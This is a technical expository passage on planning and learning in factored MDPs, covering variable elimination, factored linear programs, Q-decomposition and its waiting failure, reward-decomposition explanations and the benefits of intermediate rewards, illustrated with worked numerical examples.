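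### Variable elimination

The linear program for m machines has (m + 1) · 2ᵐ constraints, one for each state and action, which is 80 for four machines and about 45 trillion for forty. For each action, the constraints all hold exactly when the maximum over states of the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is at most zero. This difference is a sum of local rewards, basis functions and backprojections, all with small scopes, so the planner needs a way to maximise such a sum without visiting every state.

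*Variable elimination* does this by maximising over one variable at a time. Guestrin and colleagues use an example with four binary variables and four functions that each depend on two of them: $f_1$ on the first and second variables, $f_2$ on the first and third, $f_3$ on the second and fourth, and $f_4$ on the third and fourth. The task is to find the largest value of the sum of the four functions.

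Only $f_3$ and $f_4$ depend on $x_4$. For each of the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$, the algorithm finds the better value of $x_4$ and records the result in a new table:

$$e_1(x_2,x_3) = \max_{x_4} \big[ f_3(x_2,x_4) + f_4(x_3,x_4) \big]$$

This table replaces $f_3$ and $f_4$, which eliminates $x_4$. Eliminating $x_3$ in the same way produces a table over $x_1$ and $x_2$, which the algorithm adds to $f_1$ before taking the largest of the four entries. Trying all 16 states takes 63 operations (48 additions and 15 comparisons), and Guestrin and colleagues give a figure of 23 for variable elimination. That figure matches the 20 additions plus the 3 comparisons in the last step. The first two eliminations also use 8 comparisons, and including them gives 31 operations, which is consistent with the figure of 63 because that includes all its comparisons.

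The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. In a ring of 40 machines with single-machine basis functions, each elimination involves one machine and at most two others, so it requires checking at most eight combinations. The whole maximisation requires checking at most 320 combinations, compared with about 1.1 trillion if every state were enumerated.

### The factored linear program

Variable elimination maximises a sum of known functions, but here the weights are still unknown. Guestrin and colleagues solve this by building the eliminations into the linear program itself. Every entry of every intermediate table becomes a new unknown, and inequalities replace the maximum. For the table $e_1$ above, they are

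$$u_{x_2,x_3} \ge f_3(x_2,x_4) + f_4(x_3,x_4) \quad \text{for } x_4 = 0 \text{ and } x_4 = 1$$

If an unknown is at least as large as both sums, it is at least as large as their maximum. Guestrin and colleagues prove that the resulting program allows exactly the same weights as the program with one constraint per state. Compressing the constraints therefore adds no error, and the only approximation comes from the choice of basis functions.

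For a ring of four machines, the factored program is larger than the direct version, with 149 unknowns, 89 equations and 115 inequalities compared with 5 unknowns and 80 inequalities. But the factored program grows only with the square of the number of machines, while the direct version grows exponentially.

How much computation the factored form saves depends on which variables appear together. Consider a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between two variables if some function in the sum depends on both. Eliminating a variable connects all its remaining neighbours to one another, since they now share a table. The *induced width* is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is eliminated, and the computation required is exponential in this number. A ring of any length with single-machine basis functions has induced width 2 if elimination follows the ring. A square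 grid of 900 machines, 30 on a side, has an induced width of at least 30 in any order, so some table would need over a billion entries.

The elimination order also affects the size of the tables. In a network where one server connects to every client and the clients do not connect to one another, eliminating the server first creates a table over all the clients, while eliminating the clients first keeps every table small. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but good heuristics exist for many practical problems.

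### Approximate policy iteration

Guestrin and colleagues' second algorithm is an approximate form of policy iteration. It fits $\hat V$ to the current policy, switches to the policy that looks best under $\hat V$, and repeats. The results depend heavily on how it measures the quality of the fit.

Koller and Parr show that fitting an approximate value function can fail when each state is weighted by how often the current policy visits it. In their example, four states, 0 to 3, stand in a row, and the two middle ones give a reward of 1. The agent moves left or right and succeeds with probability 0.9. The algorithm approximates the value function with a parabola, fitted by least squares with the visit-frequency weights. If the policy is always to move right, the agent spends 89% of its time in state 3 and 0.1% in state 0, so the fit largely ignores state 0 and wrongly gives it a higher value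 than state 1. The algorithm then switches to always moving left, makes the mirror-image error, and alternates between these two bad policies forever. With equal weights for all states, it finds the optimal policy in two rounds.

Guestrin and colleagues instead minimise the largest error in any state, which the same factored linear program can do. They also have to store the policy, so they use Koller and Parr's *decision list*. If each action affects only a few variables, the benefit of an action over doing nothing depends only on those variables and their parents. The planner sorts the cases by benefit, and the agent takes the action for the first case that matches the current state. For the approximate policy in the ring of four, the list begins "if a machine and the neighbour before it have both failed, reboot the machine; otherwise, reboot any failed machine". When actions affect many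 variables at once, these lists can become unwieldy, and Guestrin and colleagues recommend the plain linear program because it needs no explicit policy.

### Experiments with networks of machines

Guestrin and colleagues tested the algorithms on the administrator's problem with several network shapes, including rings, stars and a ring of rings. The discount factor was 0.95 and each working machine paid 1, except for one machine in the ring that paid 2. They could compute the true optimal value only for networks of up to ten machines. The following results come from policy iteration:

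| Network | Basis functions | How the algorithm fits the values | Error in the value function | Loss of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| star, one server and up to 6 clients | single machines | smallest largest error | 12% | none |
| one-way ring of 8 | neighbouring pairs | smallest largest error | about 10% | 6% |
| one-way ring of 8 | neighbouring pairs | least squares | 12% | 9% |

In all three cases the policy was better than the error in its value function would suggest, as in the ring of four. In the star, least squares also led to the optimal policy. However, a loss of 6% in a ring of only eight machines is not negligible, and results from such small networks cannot show how the loss changes as the network grows.

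For larger networks, Guestrin and colleagues report the *Bellman error*, the largest difference between $\hat V$ and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in any state. Variable elimination can compute it without listing the states. If the error is ε, the policy that acts on $\hat V$ loses at most 2γε / (1 − γ) compared with the optimal one. They found that the error grew very slowly with the number of states. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the policies are good, because the bound can be far larger than the actual loss. In the ring of four, the linear program's solution has a Bellman error of 1.56, so the bound is 59, while the optimal value is at most 74 and the actual loss is at most 1.3.

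The evidence on running time is stronger. On a 359 MHz workstation, policy iteration in the one-way ring took time roughly proportional to (n · |A|)^1.5 for n machines and |A| actions. Each machine adds an action, so this growth is close to n^3, and a cubic curve fitted the measured times.

The linear program was much faster than policy iteration. When both used single-machine basis functions, policy iteration found slightly better policies for some network sizes. But the linear program with functions over three consecutive machines produced better policies than policy iteration with single-machine functions, and still took less time. Guestrin and colleagues therefore suggest trying the linear program first.

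### Comparison with tree-based planners

An older family of planners groups states instead of adding up functions. These planners represent the value function as a decision tree, or as a decision diagram in which branches can merge, with one value at each leaf. They build this structure themselves, so nobody has to choose basis functions. The drawback, as with reward trees, is that each distinct value needs its own leaf.

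Guestrin and colleagues compared a rule-based version of their linear program with Apricodd, a planner that uses approximate decision diagrams, on two problems that Boutilier and colleagues had designed to show the best and worst cases for such methods. Both problems, Linear and Expon, have n binary variables and give a reward of 1 when all variables are true and 0 otherwise, so the reward is for a joint goal, like finishing every part of a task. In Linear, each action sets one variable to true and all later ones to false. A diagram with n + 1 leaves can express the optimal value function, and Apricodd was faster, though both planners found the same policy. In Expon, Apricodd's running time grew exponentially, while the linear program found the optimal policy in polynomial time using only a constant and one basis function per variable.

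Single-variable functions are enough in Expon, even though the goal depends on all the variables. The optimal policy counts upward in binary, and a sum of the variables with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on equals the number that the digits represent. The sum therefore ranks all the states correctly, which is all an agent needs when its actions are deterministic. Equal weights would rank the states wrongly, because the step from 0111 to 1000 is progress but reduces the number of true variables from three to one.

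On a more detailed administrator's problem, where rebooting a machine also kills its running process, the two planners performed similarly up to four or five machines. With more machines, Apricodd became slower and its policies got worse. Guestrin and colleagues spent considerable time tuning Apricodd, with help from its developers, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but they chose problems whose parts interact only weakly, which favours sums of small functions. In 2008, Szita and Lőrincz observed that applications of factored planning were mostly artificial tests of this kind. They described one exception, the strategy game FreeCraft, where the linear-programming method solved several scenarios and its solutions carried over to larger ones.

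### Choosing the basis functions

The method depends on the designer's choice of basis functions. Guestrin and colleagues recommend choosing functions that can express the reward exactly. In their experiments, a constant and a separate function for each variable often did well. If that is not enough, they suggest adding functions of a variable and one of its parents, which capture influence over one step, and then functions of larger groups.

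In the ring of four, suppose the designer adds a function for each neighbouring pair, equal to 1 when both machines work, and gives all four functions the same weight. With machines 2 and 3 down, rebooting machine 2 instead of machine 3 gives, on average, 0.42 more working pairs at the next step and only 0.02 fewer working machines. If the weight on pairs is more than about 6% of the weight on single machines, the agent correctly reboots machine 2.

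The Bellman error can also guide the choice of functions, because computing it identifies the state where it occurs. The designer can then add a function that distinguishes this state from others. Szita and Lőrincz describe early attempts to automate the search, such as adding whichever function reduces the Bellman error most, but they know of no general procedure.

### When the method fails

A large induced width prevents the planner from finishing, whereas a poor set of basis functions gives a poor policy. A single wide function is enough to make the induced width large. In the "reverse star", every machine influences a central one, so the backprojection of the central machine's basis function depends on the entire network. With tables, the running time in Guestrin and colleagues' experiments grew exponentially. But in their version of the problem, the central machine depends on only one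 other machine at a time, and an algorithm that used rules instead of tables took polynomial time. On the ordinary star, where all tables are small, the rule-based algorithm was slower because managing the rules took extra work.

A reward for a service that needs every machine causes the same problem when it is represented as a table. Representing it with rules avoids the problem, as in Linear and Expon, but rules do not help when many overlapping terms connect the variables densely.

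The planner can then give up some accuracy. De Farias and Van Roy proposed checking only a random sample of the constraints, which risks violating some of the others. Kveton and Hauskrecht instead replace each constraint with several stricter ones. They divide its terms into overlapping groups and require each group to satisfy its own inequality. If every group does, their sum satisfies the original constraint. The amount of computation then depends on the induced width within each group instead of the whole problem. However, the program may exclude good weights, because each inequality must hold even in its group's worst case, and the worst cases of different groups can require conflicting values of a shared variable. Their error guarantee includes an extra term for this loss. They demonstrate the method on a problem with more than 2¹⁰⁰ states, but leave open how best to choose the groups.

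### Factored value iteration

Szita and Lőrincz avoid linear programming. Their algorithm repeatedly performs a round of value iteration on $\hat V$ and then fits the basis functions to the result. With an ordinary least-squares fit, the estimates can grow without limit. Suppose there are two states, both of which always lead to state 2, and no rewards, so the true values are zero. Let the only basis function be 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. With weight 1 and γ = 0.95, the updated value of both states is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The closest fit to (1.9, 1.9) has weight 1.14, so each round multiplies the weight by 1.14.

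This growth happens because the fit can produce values with a larger maximum than the values it receives. Szita and Lőrincz scale the fit down so that its output never has a larger maximum than its input. Discounting then shrinks the difference between any two estimates at every round, so the algorithm converges to the same answer from any starting point. They also prove that a random sample of states is enough, and that the sample's size grows only polynomially in the number of variables, so the method doesn't have to build a large table.

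However, the scaled fit is no longer the closest one and may be wrong even when the basis functions could express V\* exactly. The method's error is guaranteed to be at most the error of the scaled fit to V\* divided by 1 − γ, or 20 times that error when γ = 0.95. Szita and Lőrincz support the method with proofs, which don't show how its policies compare in practice with those of the linear program.

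### When the split is exact

In some problems the value does keep the reward's structure. Suppose that no machine influences another, and each has its own administrator who sees only that machine. A machine's next condition then depends only on its current condition and its administrator's action. Backprojection adds no other machines, so for any fixed set of policies, the value of a local reward has the same scope as the reward over any horizon. Such problems are *transition-independent*.

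If every local reward also depends on only one machine, each machine's optimal policy can be computed separately, and V\* is exactly the sum of the separate optimal values. Twenty machines then require solving twenty problems with two states each, instead of one with over a million.

When a local reward depends on two machines, its exact value function still has a small scope, but the administrators can no longer plan separately. If one reward depends on machines 1 and 2 and another on machines 2 and 3, the best action for machine 2 depends on both rewards. A limit on the total number of reboots also couples the machines, even if the transitions and rewards do not.

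## Learning a policy with one value estimate per local reward

A fixed policy's value is the sum of one part per local reward. An agent can therefore estimate each part from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities, and use the sum of the estimates to choose actions. This sum is reliable only if all the estimates refer to the same future behaviour, and a natural way of learning them breaks that condition.

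### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give each local reward its own learner. At every step, each learner passes its Q-values for all possible actions to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The office robot would have a learner each for coffee, mail and tidiness, and its Q-values might be:

| Action | Coffee | Mail | Tidiness | Sum |
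|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch coffee | −5 | −4 | −10 | −19 |
| clean the laboratory | −12 | −4 | −6 | −22 |

The robot fetches coffee. If each learner only recommended its best action, the recommendations for coffee and tidiness would cancel out, because a recommendation doesn't include how much reward depends on following it.

Each learner corrects its estimates after every step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state x, the j-th local reward pays $r_j$, and the next state is x′. The learner then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

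$$Q_j(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(x,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(x',a')\,]$$

The formula does not specify which next action a′ to use. *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest value in the learner's own table, while *Sarsa* uses the action that the agent takes next. Russell and Zimdars report that local Sarsa learners produce a globally optimal policy, but local Q-learners do not.

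### The agent that waits for ever

Suppose an agent has three actions. Left ends the episode and pays 1 on term A, right ends it and pays 1 on term B, and waiting pays nothing and changes nothing. The best possible return is 1, and the agent gets it by going left or right at once. With γ = 0.9, local Q-learning arrives at these values:

| Action | Term A | Term B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
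| right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Learner A's value for waiting is correct if the agent goes left next, and learner B's is correct if it goes right next, but the agent can't do both. The sum counts both rewards, so waiting looks best at every step, and the agent waits forever and receives no reward. More training does not help, because each table is already correct for its own reward. The same error arose in the ring administrator's problem, where taking separate maxima assumed that one reboot could be used on several machines.

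If both learners instead evaluate the policy that the agent follows, at most one of them can predict a reward. When the policy is to go left after waiting, waiting is worth 0.9 on term A and 0 on term B. Longer delays lower the total further, so waiting is never worth more than 0.9 in total, and the agent acts instead of waiting.

The fault can also occur when the payments are unequal. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same example with payments r₁ and r₂. Waiting scores γ(r₁ + r₂), so with payments of 3 and 1 the agent waits forever whenever γ is above 0.75. They call such a state an *attractor*, and also find attractors in ordinary navigation. Suppose three fruits lie two moves away in three directions, with a wall in the fourth. At γ = 0.9, a step towards one fruit scores γ + 2γ³ = 2.36, because it leads away from the other two.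 Walking into the wall scores 3γ² = 2.43, so the agent keeps doing that.

Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors if, for every learner, no action is worse than losing a turn, as in scheduling problems where each learner tracks the progress of one job. In a maze with reversible, deterministic moves and no penalties, a discount factor of at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions, is enough to prevent attractors. With four actions the limit is 1/3, and at that discount factor a fruit ten moves away counts for about 0.00005 of its value.

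### Evaluating one shared policy

The remedy is to use the same next action in every learner's update, namely the one with the highest summed value:

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(x',a')$$

The updates then add up to ordinary Q-learning on the total reward, so the sum of the tables converges to Q\*. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues call this method drQ in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They prove that each table also converges to the value of its own term under the optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. This is harder to prove than convergence of the sum because the best joint action can change early in learning, which changes the values each table should contain. The proof relies on these changes ending after finitely many updates.

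Sarsa also avoids the waiting error, but it learns values for the agent's behaviour during training, including random exploratory actions. An agent that stops exploring after training therefore follows a slightly different policy from the one it learned values for.

The equivalence with Q-learning requires every learner to observe the full state, which gives up much of the saving. If the learner for machine 3 observes only machines 2 and 3, it cannot predict whether the administrator will reboot machine 3 next, because that also depends on the other machines. Laroche and colleagues cannot guarantee convergence in such cases. Local Q-learning converges with small local states if each one is enough to predict its own next value, but it converges to the overoptimistic sums.

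A compromise is to evaluate a policy that picks every action with equal probability. All learners then assume the same future behaviour, each can use a small local state, and their estimates sum exactly to the value of that random policy. In the waiting example, waiting scores 0.86, so the agent acts. However, this method undervalues plans that need several correct moves in a row. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or enter a corridor that gives a reward of 10 after three further moves. Each move has four options, only one of which is correct, and the agent gets nothing after a mistake. At γ = 0.9, entering is worth 7.29 if the agent always chooses correctly, but only 0.11 if it moves at random.

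Laroche and colleagues compared these updates in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with about 37 fruits and two randomly moving ghosts. Each fruit gives a reward of 1, and each contact with a ghost gives −10. The whole game has about 10²⁸ states, but a learner for one fruit needs only 76 and a learner for one ghost needs 5,776.

Local Q-learning scored best at γ = 0.4 and very poorly at γ = 0.9. The shared-action update came close to the best score at γ = 0.9, even though its learners saw only local states. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the shared-action update did better, even with 100 times the noise variance. A fruit ten moves away is worth 0.39 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.0003 at γ = 0.4, where even slight noise can hide it.

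Local Q-learning also has an advantage near ghosts. Its value estimates for ghosts assume that the agent will dodge at the next step, while the shared-action learners cannot predict the agent's next action, which makes their estimates too cautious. Combining local Q-learning for ghosts with the shared action for fruits performed very well, even at high discount factors.

### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

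Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) made separate value estimates widely known with *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one network with a separate output, or head, for each local reward. In the basic form, every head uses local Q-learning. They acknowledge that the summed values generally do not lead to an optimal policy, but accept this because a function of a few variables is easier to learn than the value of the whole game.

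The Hybrid Reward Architecture was first tested on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent collects five fruits placed at random among ten locations. It learned faster than a standard deep Q-learning method (DQN) with an identical network. It did best when its heads evaluated the random policy instead of using local Q-learning. Removing the irrelevant inputs from each head improved it further, but the same change made DQN worse.

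"Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning" tests its method mainly on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Touching a ghost costs the player a life but no points, so the paper adds an intermediate reward of −1,000 for contact. It then gives each pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward term.

The agent learned how readily it could reach each location on the map, rather than learning every object's value separately. It calculated an object's Q-values by multiplying the values for reaching the object's location by the object's reward. This took close to 1,800 value functions, each with about 1,000 states, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for the full screen input. These functions evaluated random movement, so the game's results are not evidence that local Q-learning works.

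| Method | Score, fixed start | Score, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| best earlier result in the literature | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with the same object positions as input | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C, a deep learning method that does not learn a separate value for each local reward, trained on 800 million frames, while the new agent trained on about 150 million. The A3C result makes it unlikely that screen preprocessing explains the difference in scores. But the new agent had hand-designed components that A3C lacked, including its location values and exploration bonuses, so the scores do not isolate the effect of splitting the reward.

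The plain sum also failed when only a few pellets remained, because the ghost penalties outweighed them and the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing the level. Van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the combined values of the point-scoring heads to lie between 0 and 1 and reduced the ghost weight to −10. The last few pellets then had as much influence as a full screen of them, so the agent no longer maximised a sum with fixed weights. They also report the game's maximum score of 999,990, but the agent reached it by recording and replaying action sequences that had completed a level without losing a life. This works because the game is deterministic from a fixed start, and the recordings do not generalise.

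Later work kept the separate heads and changed how they learn. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes RD², a 2020 method with a similar network. Its heads all use the action with the highest summed value, as in drQ. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method in which separate reward channels can represent values on different scales. This is useful in Ms. Pac-Man, where rewards differ in size by three orders of magnitude. Splitting gains from losses also makes it possible to use a logarithmic scale, since logarithms are not defined for negative numbers.

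*Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each reward term's Q-value by a weight before adding them, so a user can reduce or remove the influence of any term. Its version of Q-learning also uses the best action under these weights in its updates. If the user changes the weights only after training, the Q-tables still estimate the old policy's values. If those estimates are accurate, choosing the action with the highest reweighted sum performs at least as well as the old policy under the new weights, but it may not be optimal.

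### Local rewards for many agents

Separate rewards can also reduce the experience that learning requires. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) shows this for n cooperating agents, such as traffic lights that each control one junction. Its lower bound uses a one-step problem in which each agent has two actions, one with a local reward of 1 and the other with a local reward of 0. The total reward is the average of the local rewards.

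If the learning algorithm receives only the average, each trial can produce just n + 1 different numbers, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records. The algorithm derives its final policy from that record, so it can end with at most that many policies. There are 2ⁿ combinations of correct actions, and any one policy is nearly right for only a tiny fraction of them, so m must grow at least roughly in proportion to n. For 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, Bagnell and Ng say learning would need on the order of 100,000 days. With its constants included, their bound guarantees only that it needs at least about 2,800 days, which is still impractical.

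An algorithm that observes each agent's reward needs one trial. It tries any action for every agent, keeps the actions that earned a reward of 1, and switches the rest.

For problems with many steps and random transitions, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials needs to grow only with log n. Each trial provides data about every agent at once, and the extra trials make it unlikely that any of the n local tables is badly wrong. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 therefore only doubles the log n factor. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows which agents influence each other, that each agent has few neighbours, and that some exploration policy visits every local situation often enough. The algorithm also has to plan with the estimated model, which can take a lot of computation.

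Another experiment tested the idea on the network of machines using REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The number of examples it needed grew roughly linearly with the number of agents when it used only the global reward, but stayed about the same, even with over 100 agents, when it used rewards from each agent's neighbourhood.

However, this local version is not guaranteed to find the best joint policy, because an agent that learns only from nearby rewards ignores its effect on distant ones. If an action raises one agent's reward by 0.6 but lowers a distant agent's by 1, the first agent will take it and reduce the total by 0.4. Bagnell and Ng's proof avoids this problem by using the local rewards to estimate the model but choosing the policy by total reward.

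A designer who writes the reward as a sum already computes each term separately, and loses this advantage only if they pass just the total to the learning algorithm.

### Regret bounds for factored MDPs

*Regret* is the reward that an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward that the agent collected while learning. For any general-purpose algorithm, there is an MDP with S states and A actions on which its regret after T steps is at least on the order of √(SAT). Each additional machine in the ring doubles S, so twenty more machines multiply this bound by over 1,000.

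Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, prove much smaller bounds for agents that know which variables each local table depends on. When all tables have the same size, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\tau\, m \sqrt{J K T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here τ is the length of an episode, m the number of state variables, K the number of values per variable, and J the number of settings of a table's scope. Going from twenty to forty variables doubles the bound if the tables stay the same size. The proof treats each local reward as separately observed.

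One of their two algorithms starts each episode by sampling a model according to its probability given the data so far. The other chooses the most favourable model that is still plausible, which leads the agent to explore actions that might turn out well. Both then follow a near-optimal policy for the chosen model. Osband and Van Roy assume that a planner can find that policy, although planning in a factored MDP can take exponential time.

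Two papers from 2020 reduced the bounds further. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* gives separate terms for learning the transitions and the rewards. If the agent is given the reward function, as it can be when a designer wrote it, the reward term disappears. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* improves on Osband and Van Roy's bound by a factor of √(nHΓ), for n variables with at most Γ values each and episodes of H steps. With 20 two-valued variables and 100 steps, this factor is about 63. The tighter bound does not imply that the newer algorithm learns 63 times faster in practice.

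*Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (Deng, Devic and Juba, 2021) removed the assumption of a ready-made planner. Its algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each local reward and transition table, and searches for the weights of a value function made of small basis functions. It uses variable elimination to find constraints that the current weights violate, and each one rules out part of the remaining space of weights.

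The algorithm runs in polynomial time and, unlike earlier algorithms for factored MDPs, does not require variables to change independently. For example, in a grid where moving objects cannot share a cell, the cells' contents depend on each other because an object in one cell cannot also be in another.

Deng and colleagues assume that the given basis functions express the optimal value function exactly at every step of an episode, and that eliminating the variables never produces a large table. The first assumption is demanding, because functions that each depend on a single machine could not express the optimal values exactly even in the ring of four machines.

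*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, as the smallest number of episodes in which unstructured learning can find a policy within ε of optimal. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles M different rewards in one environment with nearly the same number of episodes, multiplied only by log M. Its bound still includes the full number of states, S, and the paper leaves open whether structure shared among the rewards could lower it.

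Real systems seldom factor exactly, so *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) allows approximate factoring of both the transitions and the reward. Suppose a failed neighbour lowered a machine's chance of working from 0.95 to 0.94, instead of halving it. Leaving the neighbour out would halve the machine's table, and using 0.945 in both cases would be wrong by only 0.005. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the method needs fewer samples but does not give an exact solution, because part of the error comes from the simplified model and more data cannot remove it.

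### Explaining a choice by reward term

Separate values also help a person see why an agent prefers one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's Q-values from the other's, reward by reward. When the robot chooses between fetching coffee and cleaning, the differences are +7 for coffee, 0 for mail and −4 for tidiness, which add up to +3 in favour of fetching coffee.

Such a list is hard to read when it has dozens of terms, so "Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition" defines a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, along with the disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary. For the robot, the advantage of 7 in coffee is enough, since the disadvantages total 4.

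*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an agent's actions by expected rewards, and decomposition is prominent among them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds the expected timing of each reward term. The timing can distinguish an action that brings a small benefit soon from one that brings a larger benefit much later, even if their discounted values are the same.

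An explanation is accurate only if the values describe what the agent will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with gold, a treasure that ends the episode, and cliffs. The agent trained with local Q-learning stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Its separate values showed that this was the waiting problem again. After a useless move, the gold value still included the future gold and the treasure value still included the future treasure, whereas taking the treasure would end the episode without the gold. The agents trained with drQ and Sarsa found the optimal policy.

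Even correct values can mislead, because they depend on how the designer split the total reward. Take the two versions of the reward for the services that share server 2. Suppose only server 3 works, and compare rebooting server 2 with doing nothing, by the reward at the next step if nothing else changes:

| Decomposition | Difference in first term | Difference in second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
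| one term per service | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| with X₂ moved from the second term to the first | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The reboot appears as a pure gain in the first row and as a trade-off in the second. Under local Q-learning, the way the reward is split can also change the agent's behaviour. If one learner handled both rewards in the waiting example, it would value waiting at 0.9 and the agent would act.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of a reward function and has it return named components. It is worth checking that the components add up to the original reward, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because both rows of the table pass. A designer can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the terms before seeing any explanation, or by reporting terms that share variables as one group. Grouping the two services gives +1 for both versions.

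If the reward is split sensibly, the explanations can show which parts of it guide the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft receives 100 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash. The simulator adds intermediate rewards for approaching the pad, slowing down, staying upright and touching the ground with the legs. Agents trained with drQ and Sarsa landed reliably, but their choices depended almost entirely on the intermediate rewards. Even close to the pad, where a crash was the main danger, the terms for speed and distance outweighed the rewards for landing and crashing. These terms were good enough to guide the agents to safe landings here, but an error in one of them would have affected nearly every decision.

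## What intermediate rewards gain, and how they change the best policy

In Lunar Lander, rewards for approaching the pad and slowing down guided the agents to safe landings. A reward for landing alone would match the goal more closely, but an untrained agent seldom lands, so it would seldom receive that reward. Intermediate rewards reinforce progress that even an untrained agent sometimes makes by accident. They also change the total reward that the agent maximises, and the policy with the highest new total may never finish the task.

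### Why a reward for the finished task teaches so little

Suppose a task has 20 parts and an untrained agent finishes each one independently half the time. If it is rewarded only for finishing all 20, it receives a reward about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. In every other episode it receives 0, whether it finished 19 parts or none, so it cannot tell which actions helped. With a reward of 1 per part, it can compare episodes where it finished more parts with those where it finished fewer, from the start of training.

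Long tasks have the same problem even when they have no separate parts. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses a row of 60 states in which the agent starts at the left end and moves left or right to reach a goal at the right end. Going straight there takes 59 moves, while an agent that moves at random needs 59 × 60 = 3,540 on average. After the first success, Q-learning raises only the value of the last move before the goal, so the agent has to pass along the row many more times before the reward affects its choice at the start.

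Andre and Teller (1999) faced the problem on a larger scale in *Evolving Team Darwin United*. They used genetic programming, which creates new computer programs by recombining and mutating the more successful ones, to produce a team for a simulated soccer tournament. The first programs could barely run to the ball. Andre and Teller write that if only goals and wins had counted, scoring even once would have been "a needle in a haystack search problem".

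### What rewards for subgoals gain

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, measure the gain in rounds of value iteration. They assume deterministic moves and initial values of zero. After k rounds, only states within k steps of a reward have a value above zero, so an agent anywhere else cannot use the values to choose a move. If the only reward is at the goal, the number of rounds needed is therefore the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal.

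Suppose every route passes the same subgoals in the same order, and the agent can reach each subgoal only once per episode. With a reward at each subgoal, the number of rounds falls to the longest distance between consecutive rewards. In one small grid, the number falls from 8 to 3. A 60-step route with a subgoal every three steps would need 3 rounds instead of 60. The agent still takes the shortest path, because every route collects the same rewards.

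Value iteration updates every state in every round, so this count leaves out the time a learner spends finding its first reward. The experiments include that time. Zhai and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in a maze with a single path and in a larger one where keys and locked doors control three routes. Every agent received a reward of 10 at the exit. Some also received 1 at marked squares in the first maze, or 2 for each key and door in the second.

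| Maze | Training episodes | Agents that reach the exit, exit reward only | Agents that reach the exit, with subgoal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| single path | 18 | 6% | 59% |
| single path | 36 | 10% | 100% |
| locked doors | 40 | 3% | 90% |
| locked doors | 160 | 74% | 100% |

Three deep learning methods showed a similar gain. In a small Pac-Man game, a reward of 1 for each food pellet raised the win rate after 1,000 episodes from 0.6% to 78%. After 2,500 episodes, the win rate was 96.0% without the food reward and 98.4% with it, so the reward mainly sped up training.

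The theory is less informative about tasks with several routes. It guarantees that the agent always heads for the nearest subgoal, and so eventually reaches the goal, only if γ + γʰ ≤ 1, where h is the smallest number of steps between subgoals. For larger sums, the range of rewards that Zhai and colleagues permit is empty. With γ = 0.9, subgoals would have to be at least 22 steps apart. Yet one of the mazes in their experiments has a route of 12 steps, including keys and doors, and agents learn it well at that discount factor. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments are better evidence for tasks of this kind than the theorem.

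### Step penalties and the size of subgoal rewards

A designer can also speed up learning without rewarding any subgoal. In the row of 60 states, the designer can give a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. If all Q-values start at zero, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which drives it towards new states. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Koenig and Simmons that learning time then grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With a reward only at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially.

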